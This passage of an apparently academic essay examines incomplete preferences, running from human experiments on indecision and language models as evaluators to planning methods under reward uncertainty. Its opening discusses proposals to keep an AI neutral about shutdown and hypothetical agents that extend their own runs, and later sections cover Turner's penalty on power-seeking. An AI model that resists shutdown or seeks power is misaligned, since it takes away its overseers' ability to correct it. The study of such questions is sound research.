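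He also argues that an agent that cares about people should treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing may be dangerous. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, a model of a machine that is unsure what people want. Thornley's theorem leaves out shutdown requests.

Thorstad's arithmetic is right, but the loss arises only where the agent can extend its own run and people would want it to. In many such cases, people could grant the extra time themselves. The loss is hardest to avoid where they can't respond quickly enough. His argument about requests is more open to objection, because it assumes an agent that already cares about what people want, and Thornley's proposal is meant as protection if training fails to produce such an agent.

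### Whose preferences have the gap

In Thornley's proposal, designers deliberately give the AI a gap. The people involved may have none, since they want the system to stop when they press the button. With shared memory, people have the gap, and the planner may have definite preferences, such as preferring always to report that R and W+ are unranked. Training an AI to be neutral about when it shuts down doesn't teach it how to treat options that people can't rank.

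*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown through the human's preferences, so the robot needs no preference gap of its own. The robot's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences. She tells it what she prefers and whether she is willing to have it shut down, and every action is paired with an instruction to shut down or not. The model requires that neither her preferences over ordinary actions nor her preferences over shutdown depend on the other.

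When the gap is in people's evaluations, a money pump can work without anyone trying to exploit them. A planner could propose moving from W+ to R, ask whether anyone prefers to stay, hear no objection, and some years later propose W in the same way. People would have consented to each step and would end with something they all consider worse than what they had. To prevent this, the planner has to keep a record of what people gave up and refuse to propose anything worse. Over decades, however, those who consider the move to W may not be those who gave up W+, and Petersen's theorems, which concern a single agent with stable preferences, don't determine whether the earlier choice should bind them.

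## Experiments with people and language models

The arguments so far assume that people have gaps in their preferences. This is hard to test, because the usual evidence about a person's preferences is what she chooses. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) points out that an observer who assumes complete preferences can infer them directly from her choices, since she finds R at least as good as W if and only if she picks R when offered the two. Without that assumption, a person who picks R may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may have no ranking and have picked R because the experimenter wanted an answer.

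Asking a participant outright doesn't fully solve the problem, since she has little reason to think hard about a question with no consequences. But if "I don't know" has consequences, such as the experimenter tossing a coin to choose for her, some people will give that answer because they like coin tosses. Experimenters have therefore looked for behaviour that complete preferences can't easily explain.

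### Paying to postpone

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't choose between them, and bought neither. If the shop had had only one of them, he would happily have bought it.

*Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) tests for this kind of hesitation. A person compares a lottery with a sum of cash. She can commit to one of them now and receive a small bonus on it, or keep both open without a bonus and decide a week later. If she prefers one, she should commit to it and take the bonus, and if she is indifferent, she should commit to either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treat a willingness to give up both bonuses as a sign of a gap. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the small improvement test. They measure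 the gap as the range of cash sums that she can't rank against the lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If a lottery pays 0 or 20 and she can't rank it against sums from 8 to 11, the gap is 0.15. Their main finding is that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

The test assumes that she doesn't expect to learn anything useful during the week. Someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she will soon find out whether she needs the cash. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, make the related objection that the test works only if incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility are associated. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* offers some indirect support for this association. In that experiment, the same person could welcome a choice between some options but not others, depending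 on her preferences over the options.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested postponement with real goods. In 2013–14 and again in 2018, students at St Andrews saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets that can be made from five models. The models cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each student, who had to make a final choice from it. One student in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had postponed paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

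Of the 154 people in the analysis who could postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once, and these people postponed on nearly half the menus. When they did choose, people who could postpone were more consistent than people who had to choose. A person contradicted themselves if, for example, they chose one headset over another from one menu and did the reverse from a different menu. Of the people who could postpone, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose.

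That comparison slightly favours the first group, because people who answer fewer questions have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random. About 10 per cent were consistent when they answered only the menus that real subjects had answered, and almost none when they answered all 26. Subtracting these figures from the share of consistent subjects in each group leaves 61 per cent for the first group and 57 per cent for the second, so most of the difference disappears.

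A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that hesitation caused the contradictions. Among people who had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70 per cent of the least indecisive third. Among people who could postpone, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Postponing can have other causes too. In the first experiment people could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid for the information. But people postponed about as often in the second experiment, which allowed no trial. More worryingly, 58 people in the first experiment postponed at least once when the menu had only one headset, where waiting could gain them nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, which left 86 in that group. They accept that postponement alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

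### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl's 2015 working paper describes in detail the design of their published experiments, cited earlier as evidence for Bewley's model. Students in Maastricht made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls, each red or black. Drawing a ball of the student's chosen colour paid €15. The student knew the mix in urn A, which went from all winning balls to none in steps of five. The mix in urn B was unknown and never changed. Each time, the student could choose A, choose B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked the urn.

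Urn A gets worse with every row, so someone with a single probability for urn B should be indifferent in at most one row. If she instead thinks B's chance of winning lies anywhere from 0.33 to 0.47, the unanimity rule leaves the urns unranked in the three rows where A's chance is 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and she may tick the middle box in all three. Cettolin and Riedl found that 48 per cent of the people they analysed ticked it at least twice, usually in consecutive rows.

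The sample was small, with 55 participants, and Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 for choosing a plainly inferior option in the first or last row, though including them gave similar results. They also tested two other explanations. One was that people treat neighbouring probabilities as practically the same, but a separate lottery task showed this tendency strongly enough to explain their choices in only three of the 17 people who had ticked the box repeatedly. The other was that people are careless when two options are close. To test this, they replaced urn B with a sure €7.50, and 90 per cent of the people analysed in this version ticked the box once or never.

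In a third version, urn B paid €20. If people had a range of probabilities for B, the unranked rows should move to where A offers a better chance, and they did. People ticked the box significantly more often in the rows where A offered a 0.55 or 0.60 chance. The total number of ticks also rose, as predicted, but not significantly.

The label on the box is a weakness, since people with a gap in their preferences had to call themselves indifferent or pick an urn. Some subjects may also have ticked the box because they like randomness. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl later tested whether people who ticked the box repeatedly would pay a small amount for the random device. Half never would, and about a third always would. Those who never would fit Bewley's model and make up roughly a quarter of all subjects.

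*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) tries to separate people's reasons for randomising. It works out which choices under uncertainty could come from broad classes of complete preferences, and counts any other choice as a sign of incomplete preferences. It concludes that people randomise sometimes because they are indifferent, sometimes to hedge, and sometimes because they can't rank the options. Even flexible models of complete preferences often failed to explain choices that violated expected utility.

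### Saying "I don't know"

Experiments that offer an "I don't know" answer have found very different rates of indecision. In two studies from the 1980s, Cohen and co-authors let the experimenter choose for anyone who gave that answer, and about 10 per cent of people showed indecision. In 2015 Cubitt and co-authors let people mark rows of a list as ones where they were unsure, and 87 per cent did so at least once. But these people also had to name the row where they would switch from one option to the other, and only that row affected their payment, so they lost nothing by exaggerating their uncertainty.

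The largest of the main studies, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), recruited 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

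Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to answer honestly. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from her rankings, predicted which gamble she would choose from a pair she had never seen, and paid her that gamble. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so a guess could only make its estimate worse. People saw few details of how it worked, and Nielsen and Rigotti don't claim that honesty is always the best strategy. They checked the answers instead, and when the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent of people ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent answered "I don't know".

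In the main sample, 39 per cent of people answered "I don't know" at least once, but the answer accounted for only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 comparisons on average, and the most hesitant person used it 17 times. People tended to answer "I don't know" when the gambles had very different payoffs and "the same" when the payoffs were close, as one would expect if the two answers mean different things to them.

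*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) distinguishes indifference from incomparability by letting people select several options from a menu at once. In its experiment, which involved no risk, stable preferences that could include both indifference and incomparability explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of subjects well.

### Choices that reverse

Nielsen and Rigotti also gave everyone the same comparisons with only two possible answers, so that they had to pick a gamble. Some people answered this version first and others second. People who ranked one gamble above the other in the version with four answers picked the lower-ranked one in the forced version 14 per cent of the time. If we count a single reversal as a sign of incomplete preferences, the share of people who have them rises from 39 to 98 per cent.

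This second figure shows little, because each person had about 45 comparisons in which she could reverse herself. Someone with complete preferences who slipped on one question in twenty would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Slips were common. When one gamble paid more whatever the word was, people ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Mistakes and changes of mind can produce the same pattern.

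Stronger evidence is that the comparisons in which people most often reversed themselves were also those in which other people most often answered "I don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. Violations of transitivity also made up 4.0 per cent of forced choices, against 1.7 per cent of the rankings people gave when they could decline, or 3.3 per cent counting violations that involve ties. The headset experiment found a similar effect, but when Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeated it with money lotteries in Alicante, they found no significant overall difference between people who had to choose and people who didn't.

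### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Sign of a gap | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and co-authors | Answering "I do not know" | about 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paying to postpone at least once | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Answering "I don't know" at least once | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Using the random device at least twice | 48% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Randomising in several neighbouring rows | 50–75% |
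| Cubitt and co-authors | Marking a row "not sure" at least once | 87% |

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a sign of incomplete preferences. Randomising is more common than postponing or admitting ignorance, perhaps because it also attracts people who like gambling or want to hedge, or because a person can randomise without realising she has no preference. The share of people who show a sign also rises with the number of questions, so the share of comparisons is more useful for a planner. It was 3 per cent for Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles and about one menu in six for the headsets.

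The evidence on where the gaps come from is also mixed. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects seldom hesitated repeatedly when they knew all the probabilities, which suggests that the gaps came from beliefs. But Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps even when people knew the probabilities. When they repeated their experiment with about 300 new people who knew that the chance of a verb was one third or one half, 37 per cent still answered "I don't know" at least once. In the original experiment, 43 per cent of people who were unsure of the probability gave that answer, against 36 per cent of those who were sure.

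The tasks may explain the difference. Cettolin and Riedl's version with known probabilities compared a sure sum with a list of gambles whose chance of winning fell steadily from row to row, so people could easily find a point to switch. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed in both payoffs and appeared in random order, so each question required a new judgment of how much risk to take. If Nielsen and Rigotti's result holds more widely, telling people every probability will often fail to close a gap in their preferences.

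### How far money is from novel worlds

None of these studies asked people about anything as strange as shared memory. The nearest is a treatment in which Nielsen and Rigotti hid part of the payoffs from 200 new participants, using a symbol for an unknown amount between $0 and $20. In one question, both gambles paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb, and each paid a different unknown amount if it was. 36 per cent answered "I don't know", but 51 per cent ranked the gambles equally. In two questions that also required arithmetic to work out the payoffs, about half answered "I don't know". Overall, 76 per cent gave this answer at least once.

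These people knew that each unknown outcome was an amount of money between $0 and $20, and they wanted more money. Bounds of this kind keep a tiny risk of the outcome N from making every pair of actions unranked. People also had no reason to think either unknown amount was larger, so it made sense to call the gambles equal. Two unfamiliar worlds lack this symmetry, but a planner that asks people to compare them should still expect some to answer "the same" when they mean that they know nothing about either.

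The headsets were unfamiliar in a different way, because people had to weigh a well-known brand against a wireless model from a less familiar one. But everyone knew what a headset was for, and in the first experiment they could try them on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved value conflicts. Trying on a headset can resolve tentative incompleteness. With shared memory, even the limited trial P would show people only part of what W is like, and it might not resolve the conflict between friendship and privacy.

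Karni and Vierø give an example with larger stakes, in which a patient must choose between 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and 15 more years at 90 per cent. They refer readers to an experiment by Attema, Bleichrodt, l'Haridon and Lipman (2020), which compares individual and collective decisions using two standard methods of valuing health. In the standard gamble, researchers look for the risk of death at which a patient is indifferent between a treatment and her present illness. In the time trade-off, they look for the number of healthy years that she finds exactly as good as a longer life with the illness. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, both methods require a point of indifference, so neither is designed to detect a patient who has none.

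The money experiments therefore suggest that many people have a few gaps in their preferences, even when the options are simple and they know exactly what they would get. Gaps are probably more common when the options are complicated or very different, but nobody can calculate from a 3 per cent rate for small gambles how often people would be unable to rank two ways of life.

### Language models as evaluators

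Designers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, partly because a model will compare any two outcomes at almost no cost. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied how coherent these comparisons are. They described two states of the world, asked a model which it preferred, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers for several hundred outcomes. Larger models gave the same answer more reliably, their preferences contained fewer cycles, and a single utility function fitted their answers better. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the increase in decisiveness as a form of completeness.

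Decisiveness is not completeness in the sense used here, because the prompt gives the model no way to say that two outcomes are unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti's human subjects violated transitivity in only 4 per cent of forced choices, yet 39 per cent of them reported gaps in their preferences when they were allowed to. Similarly, a model that answers consistently may have a complete ordering, or it may have a consistent habit of filling gaps. In the second case, an evaluator's verdict on W and R reflects the habit and not what people value.

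An even split between "A" and "B" is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean indifference, a gap, or a habit of naming whichever option comes first. The small improvement test would rule out indifference if the split were still even after W+ replaced W. But a model that ignored the content of the options would also keep splitting evenly. Replacing W+ with something plainly terrible would show whether the model was ignoring the content.

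*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys reveal stable cultural values in language models and found that the models' answers changed a great deal with how the questions were presented. An evaluator's apparent preference between two novel worlds may therefore depend partly on the layout of the prompt.

Similar problems affect the human comparisons from which models learn. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has let them vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". None of these options lets visitors say that they can't rank the answers. A visitor might vote for a tie because the answers seem equally good, or because one seems more accurate and the other kinder and the visitor doesn't know how to weigh the two. "Both are bad" is a judgment of quality, and a visitor who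 chooses it may still think one answer is worse. Forced answers can mislead a program that learns from them, as the models of deference in a later section show, and a tie button removes only part of the problem. Offering Nielsen and Rigotti's four answers would separate these cases and require only one more button.

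## Computed plans that hold up under every admissible utility function

A planner that cannot rank W against R can still check whether any admissible function rates an outcome badly. Designers can set a floor and let the planner choose an option only if every admissible function rates it at or above that floor. This threshold rule only removes the options that fail the test, without looking for the best one.

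| Floor | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| 4 | S, R, P |
| 4.2 | R, P |
| 4.5 | R |
| 5.5 | none |

At a floor of 4.5, S fails on both functions, and P fails because its privacy rating is only 4.2. W and W+ fail on privacy at every floor in the table. R passes floors up to 5, and no other option passes a floor that high. Maximin also picks R, because raising the floor until one option remains finds the option with the highest worst rating.

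At a floor of 5.5, the planner has no permitted option. Even stopping fails, because it leaves people in S, which both functions rate at 4. Designers have to decide in advance what happens when no option meets the floor. They could lower the floor, ask people, or fall back on S even though it is below the floor.

A numerical floor also depends on how the columns are scaled relative to each other. If we multiply the friendship numbers by 0.1, no option passes the floor of 4.5. Designers can avoid this by using a familiar option, here S, as the floor and permitting every option that all the functions rate at least as high. Because each comparison stays within one column, S, R and P pass whatever the units. Inertia allows the same options from S, but with this floor the reference point stays fixed, so a planner that has moved to R may still move to P.

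When results are uncertain, the floor can apply to an option's expected utility or to each possible result. An even chance of R or P has an expected utility of 5.5 on friendship and 4.6 on privacy, so it passes a floor of 4.5, even though half the time it ends in P, which fails. Checking every possible result is safer when people can't undo the harm, but it is impractical if the planner counts remote possibilities, because almost any action has a tiny chance of a terrible result.

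### How a wider set shrinks the safe region

Adding a function to the admissible set can remove options from the permitted list but can never add one. Adding an average of the two columns removes nothing, because an average is never below the lower of the two numbers. A function that expresses a new concern can remove many options. Suppose a third group that cares most about tradition joins the population. Its function rates S at 5, R at 4, P at 3, W at 0 and W+ at 0.5. No option now passes a floor of 4.5, and the highest floor that any option passes falls from 5 to 4. The groups also no longer agree that R is better than S.

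Outcomes that nobody can evaluate shrink the region further. Suppose again that R carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of N. R passes a floor of 4.5 only if every admissible function assigns N a utility of at least −495. Without a lower bound on N's utility, no action with any chance of N passes any floor.

### Plans with many steps

Most plans involve a series of actions, and the standard model for them is a Markov decision process. At each step the planner is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a reward next year is worth 95 per cent of the same reward now.

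We can describe a policy by how often it visits each state, discounting later visits the same way as later rewards. Staying in S forever gives 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + …, or 20 visits to S. Spending one year in S and then moving to R for good gives one visit to S and 19 to R. If the yearly rewards are 4 in S and 5 in R, the first policy is worth 80 and the second 99. Dividing the visits by 20 turns them into probabilities, so a policy is like a lottery over states, and a reward function is like a utility function over them. A set of admissible reward functions therefore leaves policies unranked just as a set of utility functions leaves lotteries unranked.

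In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier let designers specify rewards loosely, through upper and lower bounds on each reward or comparisons that the rewards must respect. The feasible reward functions then form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Bounds alone give a box. In the example, a box would let W lie anywhere from 1 to 10 and W+ anywhere from 1.5 to 10.5. W could then be worth 10 and W+ only 1.5, so picking W+ could have a regret of 8.5. Everyone agrees that W+ is better than W, and adding that comparison cuts off this corner of the box and lowers the largest regret of picking W+ to 4.5.

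A floor is easy to check when the set is a box, meaning that each reward can vary independently between a lower and an upper bound. Visit counts are never negative, so every policy does worst when each reward is at its lower bound. An ordinary planning program can find the best policy for those lowest rewards, and if that policy fails the floor, every policy does. The policy it finds will avoid any state whose lower bound is very low, however high the upper bound.

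Regret takes more work. Let f be the visits of the planner's policy, g the visits of a rival policy, and r a feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier look for

min over f, max over g and r, of (r·g − r·f),

where r·f is the policy's total value, found by multiplying visits by rewards and adding up. They describe this as a game against an adversary who picks the reward function, and the rival policy, that make the planner's choice look worst. The planner can't solve the game one step at a time, because the adversary could then choose a different reward function at each step, which would give it too much power.

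Their solution, called constraint generation, begins with a short list of the adversary's possible moves and extends it. In the example with five options, suppose the list at first contains only the friendship function with W+ as the rival. The program picks W+, which has no regret against that move. It then searches all feasible moves for the one that hurts W+ most, and finds the privacy function with R as the rival, where W+ is 3.5 behind. It adds that move and solves the problem again. The best choice is now the lottery between W+ and R that minimised regret earlier, with regret of about 2.1 on both functions. Another search finds no move that causes more regret, so the program stops.

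The search is the slowest step. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as problems grow. They speed up one part of the work, listing every policy that is best for some feasible reward function. This applies the "best under some weighting" rule to whole policies. Each policy on the list is best throughout one region of the set of reward functions, and neighbouring regions share a flat boundary. The algorithm starts in one region and crosses each boundary to find the next policy, until it has visited every region. In the example there are two regions, one for R and one for W+. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list, which can be very large. Oh and Kim report that their algorithm is orders of magnitude faster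 than the earlier method.

### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask people. Each yes-or-no question is whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least b, the midpoint of the current bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the range. The designers can also pose the question as a standard gamble, in which the person compares the outcome with a lottery.

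They compare two ways of choosing the next question. One is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The other is to multiply each range by how often the planner's current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits that state and takes that action, and ask about the reward with the largest product. Under the second method, a very uncertain reward gets no questions if neither policy collects it.

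The researchers tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and so 50 unknown rewards. With the second way of choosing questions, they found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and brought the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100. They asked nothing about most rewards and as many as eight questions about a few. The rewards were still very uncertain when regret reached zero, with the combined width of their ranges at 67.8 per cent of its starting value. Asking about the widest range each time cut the width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

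A larger test used a computer system that shares three units of resources between two servers as demand changes, which gives 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. When the researchers planned by regret, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered on average about 106 different rewards, or 12 per cent of the total. When they planned by maximin and chose questions in the same way, the questions covered 68 per cent. Planning by regret even gave higher worst-case values than planning by maximin, except at the very start, because it led to more useful questions.

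So finding a near-optimal plan may require knowing only a small part of the reward function. This helps a planner whose users have gaps in their preferences, because a gap is harmless if no competitive plan goes near it. But the planner would concentrate its questions on outcomes like W, where people have no answer, because W has a wide range of possible utilities and the friendship function makes any plan that reaches it competitive.

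The tests don't show what happens then, because Regan and Boutilier simulated users who had an exact reward function and answered from it. Only the planner was uncertain about that function. In a footnote they allow the answer "I'm not sure", but they treat it as indifference and set the bounds close to the number in the question. If the planner asked whether W is worth at least 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10, and people said they weren't sure, it would record W as worth about 5.5. The same procedure gives W+ about 6 and P about 5.1. These are the averages of the two columns, so the planner would rank W+ first, although nobody had said so. Leaving the range open after such an answer would preserve the gap in people's evaluations, but the regret would then stay at about 2.1 however many questions the planner asked.

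### Goals that are only partly ordered

Another approach starts from people's ranking of outcomes and needs no numbers at first. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, imagine a gardener, Bob, with a robot bee that pollinates his flowers. Tulips don't last as long as the others, so Bob distinguishes four results:

- G1: the bee pollinates tulips first, then at least one other kind.
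- G2: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- G3: it pollinates only tulips.
- G4: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids, or nothing.

Bob ranks G1 first and G4 last, and leaves G2 and G3 unranked against each other. These goals depend on the order of events, so Rahmani and colleagues write them as formulas in a logic that can express "first" and "eventually". A program turns the formulas into an automaton, which reads the bee's history step by step and tracks which goals it has achieved. If the bee achieves several goals, only the most preferred ones count. Combining the automaton with a Markov decision process gives a larger process whose final states show how well the bee did.

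The weather, a bird and the bee's own movements are unpredictable, so each policy leads to a probability distribution over the four results. Rahmani and colleagues rank one distribution above another if it gives every set of results in a chosen family at least as high a probability, and at least one set a higher probability. They take three such families from earlier mathematical work, and each family defines an order on the distributions.

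The weak order uses, for each result, the set of results at least as good as it. For Bob these are {G1}, {G1, G2} and {G1, G3}, leaving out the set of all four results, which has probability one for every policy. Bader's version of stochastic dominance, which settled the case of the two boxes, makes the same comparisons. The weak-star order uses, for each result, the set of results neither equal to it nor worse. These are {G1, G2}, {G1, G3} and {G1, G2, G3}. The strong order uses every set that contains all results better than any of its members, which here means {G1}, {G1, G2}, {G1, G3} and {G1, G2, G3}.

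The choice of family can reverse a comparison. The following distributions come from an example in the paper, with the labels changed to Bob's.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| G2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| G3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| G4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both policies have a 0.5 chance of reaching G1 or G2 and a 0.3 chance of reaching G1 or G3. The first has a higher chance of reaching G1, so it ranks higher under the weak order. The second has a higher chance of avoiding G4, so it ranks higher under the weak-star order. The strong order includes both comparisons, so it leaves the policies unranked.

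The strong order matches the unanimity rule. Any utility function that respects Bob's ranking is a constant plus a weighted sum of the indicator functions of the strong order's sets, so one policy is better on the strong order exactly when every such function rates it at least as high and some function rates it higher. The other two orders also rank some pairs of policies that these functions rank in opposite ways. If G1 is worth 10, G2 and G3 are worth 1 each and G4 is worth nothing, the first policy has an expected utility of 3.2 and the second 0.8. If G2 and G3 are worth 9 each, the expected utilities are 4.8 and 7.2. Rahmani and colleagues describe the strong order as conservative, but for a designer who doesn't know how much Bob would risk for G1, it is the only one of the three that assumes nothing beyond his stated ranking.

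To find a policy, they treat the probability of ending in each set as an objective to maximise. They prove that any policy that is Pareto optimal for these objectives is undominated under the chosen order. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), covered only the weak order and required the user to supply the automaton.

In the case study, the bee has enough battery for 12 steps. It can't pollinate in the rain, and it must hide when the bird is in the same cell. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order and computed the best policy for each set. When the bee's movements were reliable, no policy gave G1 more than about a 24 per cent chance, even when the objective {G1} had 74 per cent of the weight, because G1 takes at least 12 steps and a single delay rules it out. For the weak order, they report ten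 policies in detail, and none gave the worst result, G4, more than a 2.5 per cent chance. All ten would therefore meet a 3 per cent limit on G4, even if Bob has no ranking between G2 and G3.

They then made the movements unreliable, so that the bee reached the intended cell only 70 per cent of the time. With equal weights on the objectives, reliable movements had led to a 70 per cent chance of G3 and a 24 per cent chance of G1 on all three orders. With unreliable movements, the plan switched to G2.

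| Order | Value of G2 and G3 under equal weights | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak-star | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The second column explains much of the pattern. Weighting the sets equally is equivalent to using a utility function that gives G1 a value of 1, G4 a value of 0, and the middle results the value shown in that column. As that value rises, the bee gives up its small remaining chance of G1 for a higher chance of G2. Bob never supplied this value. The method finds policies that respect his partial ranking, but picking one of them still requires weights, which here came from the choice of order and of equal weights.

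### Caution in unfamiliar states

The methods so far need someone to state the admissible set. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a robot infers such a set from an ordinary reward function. In their main example, a designer writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, without thinking about lava. When the robot later meets lava, an ordinary planner uses whatever reward the written function happens to give it, so the robot may drive straight across.

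The proposed robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, drawn only from the environments she had in mind. Many reward functions would have led to the same good behaviour on grass and dirt, but they rate lava differently. The robot samples from these functions and takes the route whose worst rating across the sample is highest, so it goes round the lava. For the same reason, it would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was valuable, such as a field of gold. The method requires the robot to be able to tell lava from dirt.

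*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) applies a similar idea to an idealised learning agent with unlimited computing power. The agent keeps a set of models of the world and follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. A single parameter sets the size of the set, and so how pessimistic the agent is. Under an assumption about the models, the designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to one as she likes, it never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. She doesn't need to list the kinds of event to avoid. A pessimistic agent explores very little, so Cohen lets it hand control to a mentor at any step. Over time, its performance comes to at least match the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

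*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) takes a different approach, attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues its task but is penalized for changing how well it could pursue a range of other reward functions, compared with doing nothing. In Turner's experiments, this penalty led agents to cause fewer side effects, even when he generated the other reward functions at random.

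We apply the penalty to the five options, using the two columns as the other functions and ignoring discounting. From S the planner can still reach 10.5 on friendship and 5 on privacy. Moving permanently to W, from which W+ is still possible, lowers the reachable privacy value to 1.5, an average change of 1.75 across the two functions. Moving permanently to R lowers the reachable friendship value to 5, an average change of 2.75. So the penalty is larger for locking in the familiar reform than for locking in shared memory. The floor and Turner's penalty can lead to opposite recommendations, because the floor protects people from outcomes that some function rates badly, while the penalty protects their ability to choose later.

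### How far worst-case guarantees can go

Turner also proved a limit on methods like Regan and Boutilier's. He first changes how they measure regret, because ordinary regret depends on units. His proportional regret is the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

(best − achieved) / (best − worst),

where "best" and "worst" are the values of the best and worst policies for that reward function. The measure avoids the problem of units, but like any rescaling by best and worst, it depends on which options are available.

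Suppose the feasible set contains a reward function and its reverse, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. If a policy loses a share x of the gap between the best and worst policies on the first function, it loses 1 − x on the second, because reversing the function swaps best and worst. The larger of x and 1 − x is at least one half. Turner concludes that if the agent can't learn which function is right, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half. A set that lets every state have any reward between the same two numbers always contains such a pair, provided the agent has a real choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives a similar limit for an agent that doesn't know the reward function, and credits it to Everitt and colleagues.

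As long as people rank at least one pair of options, such as preferring R to S, the worst case can't occur, because admissible functions that all respect that preference can't be the reverse of one another. With all five options available, a lottery that gives W+ with a 49 per cent chance and R otherwise reduces the largest proportional regret to 0.43. But if the planner must choose between only R and W+, the friendship and privacy functions are exact opposites, and the lowest regret it can guarantee is one half, by tossing a coin. The same is true of any choice between two options that people can't rank.

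Narrowing the set of admissible utility functions would help, but observing people's behaviour may not be enough to do it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, under some assumption about how the person turns rewards into actions. An observer can therefore narrow the set only by assuming something about how people plan.

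Turner also considers an agent that people can correct later. Suppose it acts for t steps, always staying where it can return to its starting state within k steps, and people then switch it to the right policy. Its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k) for any reward function, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95 and both t and k equal to 3, the limit is about 0.26. With t and k both equal to 7, it is 0.51, which is no better than the limit without correction. Turner calls it optimistic to assume that people can switch the agent to any policy. And if the agent must make an irreversible choice at the start between two states that the feasible functions rank in opposite ways, correction comes too late, and the agent may lose everything at stake.

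This makes reversibility at least as important as the floor. A limited trial that people can end is a better choice than its ratings suggest, because the planner can learn from it and go back. A floor of 4.5 rules out P because P's privacy rating is 0.3 too low, so the planner loses the chance to learn what people think of sharing memories once they have tried it.

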